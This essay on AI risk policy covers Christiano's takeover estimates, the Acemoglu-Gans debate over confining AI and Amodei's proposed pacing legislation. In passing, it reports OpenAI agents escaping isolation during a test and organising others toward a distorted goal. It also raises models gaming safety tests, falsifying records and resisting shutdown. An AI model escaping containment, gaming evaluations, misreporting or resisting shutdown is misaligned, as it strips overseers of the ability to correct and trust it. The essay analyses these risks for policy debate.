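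If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe. Christiano expects this protection to disappear soon. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals, make the important decisions and can't be stopped by people. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The risk would be lower if governments slowed development.

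In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. This is an estimate of what AI could do, not of how likely a takeover is. He thinks better scoring will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

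Christiano has led safety research at OpenAI and worked on AI safety for the US government, so the warning deserves attention. But the probabilities are personal judgments, and there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Models may also learn to do well on safety tests without becoming safer. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust precise estimates, including very low ones.

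### Confining AI or learning from its use

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Gans disagree about how to interpret incidents like the one at OpenAI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. The agents followed measures that couldn't fully describe what people wanted. In his view, AI will malfunction more often as people demand more of it, and the solution is to confine it to safe domains, much as laboratories confine dangerous pathogens.

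Gans replies that a system can be both highly intelligent and distorted, as AI safety researchers have long feared. This seems right, because the agents were capable enough to organize hundreds of others in pursuit of a badly distorted goal. Treating them only as brittle software would underestimate what a better version could do.

Gans nevertheless opposes confining AI because it would prevent people from discovering uses for it and leave experiments to a few organizations. He is optimistic that society can learn to manage AI's distortions after they appear, as it has learned to manage people's. He acknowledges an interest in a startup that strict rules might have prevented.

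The wisdom of learning about a technology's harms through use depends on whether people can withdraw it if it proves harmful. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains that Gans himself makes this distinction. Some harms are hard to assess before AI is in real use, so slowing down makes little sense if people can reverse the decision to use it, but if they can't, they may learn about the harm too late.

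Suppose a technology brings benefits of $10 million a year but has a 20% chance of also causing $100 million of harm a year, and people can find out whether it does only by using it for a year. Everyone keeps it for ten years if it is harmless, but if it is harmful, those who can withdraw it do so after the first year.

| Share of use that people can't withdraw | Expected result over ten years |
|---|---|
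| 0% | +$62 million |
| 38% | About zero |
| 50% | −$19 million |
| 100% | −$100 million |

In the first row, an 80% chance of gaining $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $90 million make the experiment well worth trying. The technology, its benefits and the probability of harm are the same in every row, but in the last row the possible loss is $900 million.

Gans's argument is therefore convincing for a tutoring program that a school can stop using next term. It is much weaker for a payment system on which every bank depends, and it fails for a system that can resist being shut down. Learning also requires people to notice the harm, which is harder if agents falsify their records.

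Confinement also has problems. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out during a test, before any public release. Axios reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A "safe domain" may not be safe in practice, because AI that can write software for a company can usually reach other computers. Strict confinement is most practical for tests and tasks that need few outside connections, but much of AI's economic value comes from tasks that need more.

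### Slowing development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed slowing the improvement of AI to give safety work more time. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could soon cure most major diseases, but that its abilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing harm to keep up. Commercial competition makes this problem worse.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their most advanced models and let outside evaluators work inside the company to test them. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

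The waiting period would slow progress more as AI took over research from people and accelerated its own development. If it takes 120 days to build each generation of models, a 75-day wait reduces the number of generations a year by 38%. If AI shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait reduces the number by 71%. But evaluators would have to find problems within the 75 days, and Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods suggests that they might not know what to look for.

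In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A few extra weeks could prevent many accidents if careful engineering is enough, but they may only delay the problem if nobody yet knows how to control a much more intelligent system.

Christiano goes further and thinks companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal an advanced system, and American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

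David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Safety rules can have this effect. A requirement that costs $50 million a year takes about 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $40 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. A rule that slows all companies may also help the one that is ahead.

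In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written before the November plan, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, so he thinks the industry shouldn't be trusted to police itself.

Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason to examine them closely, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely build. The government, rather than the companies being tested, could pay public evaluators to do the testing. These changes would reduce the rules' benefit to Anthropic without making them less effective for safety.

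Acemoglu objects more generally to leaving such decisions to experts. He argues that if AI will transform jobs, science and politics, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Citizens can decide how much risk they will accept for faster medical progress, or who should have the power to stop a company, without knowing how to train a model, despite the usual objection that most of them don't understand AI well enough. They need honest evidence about the risk, though, and for now most of it belongs to the companies whose models they would be judging.
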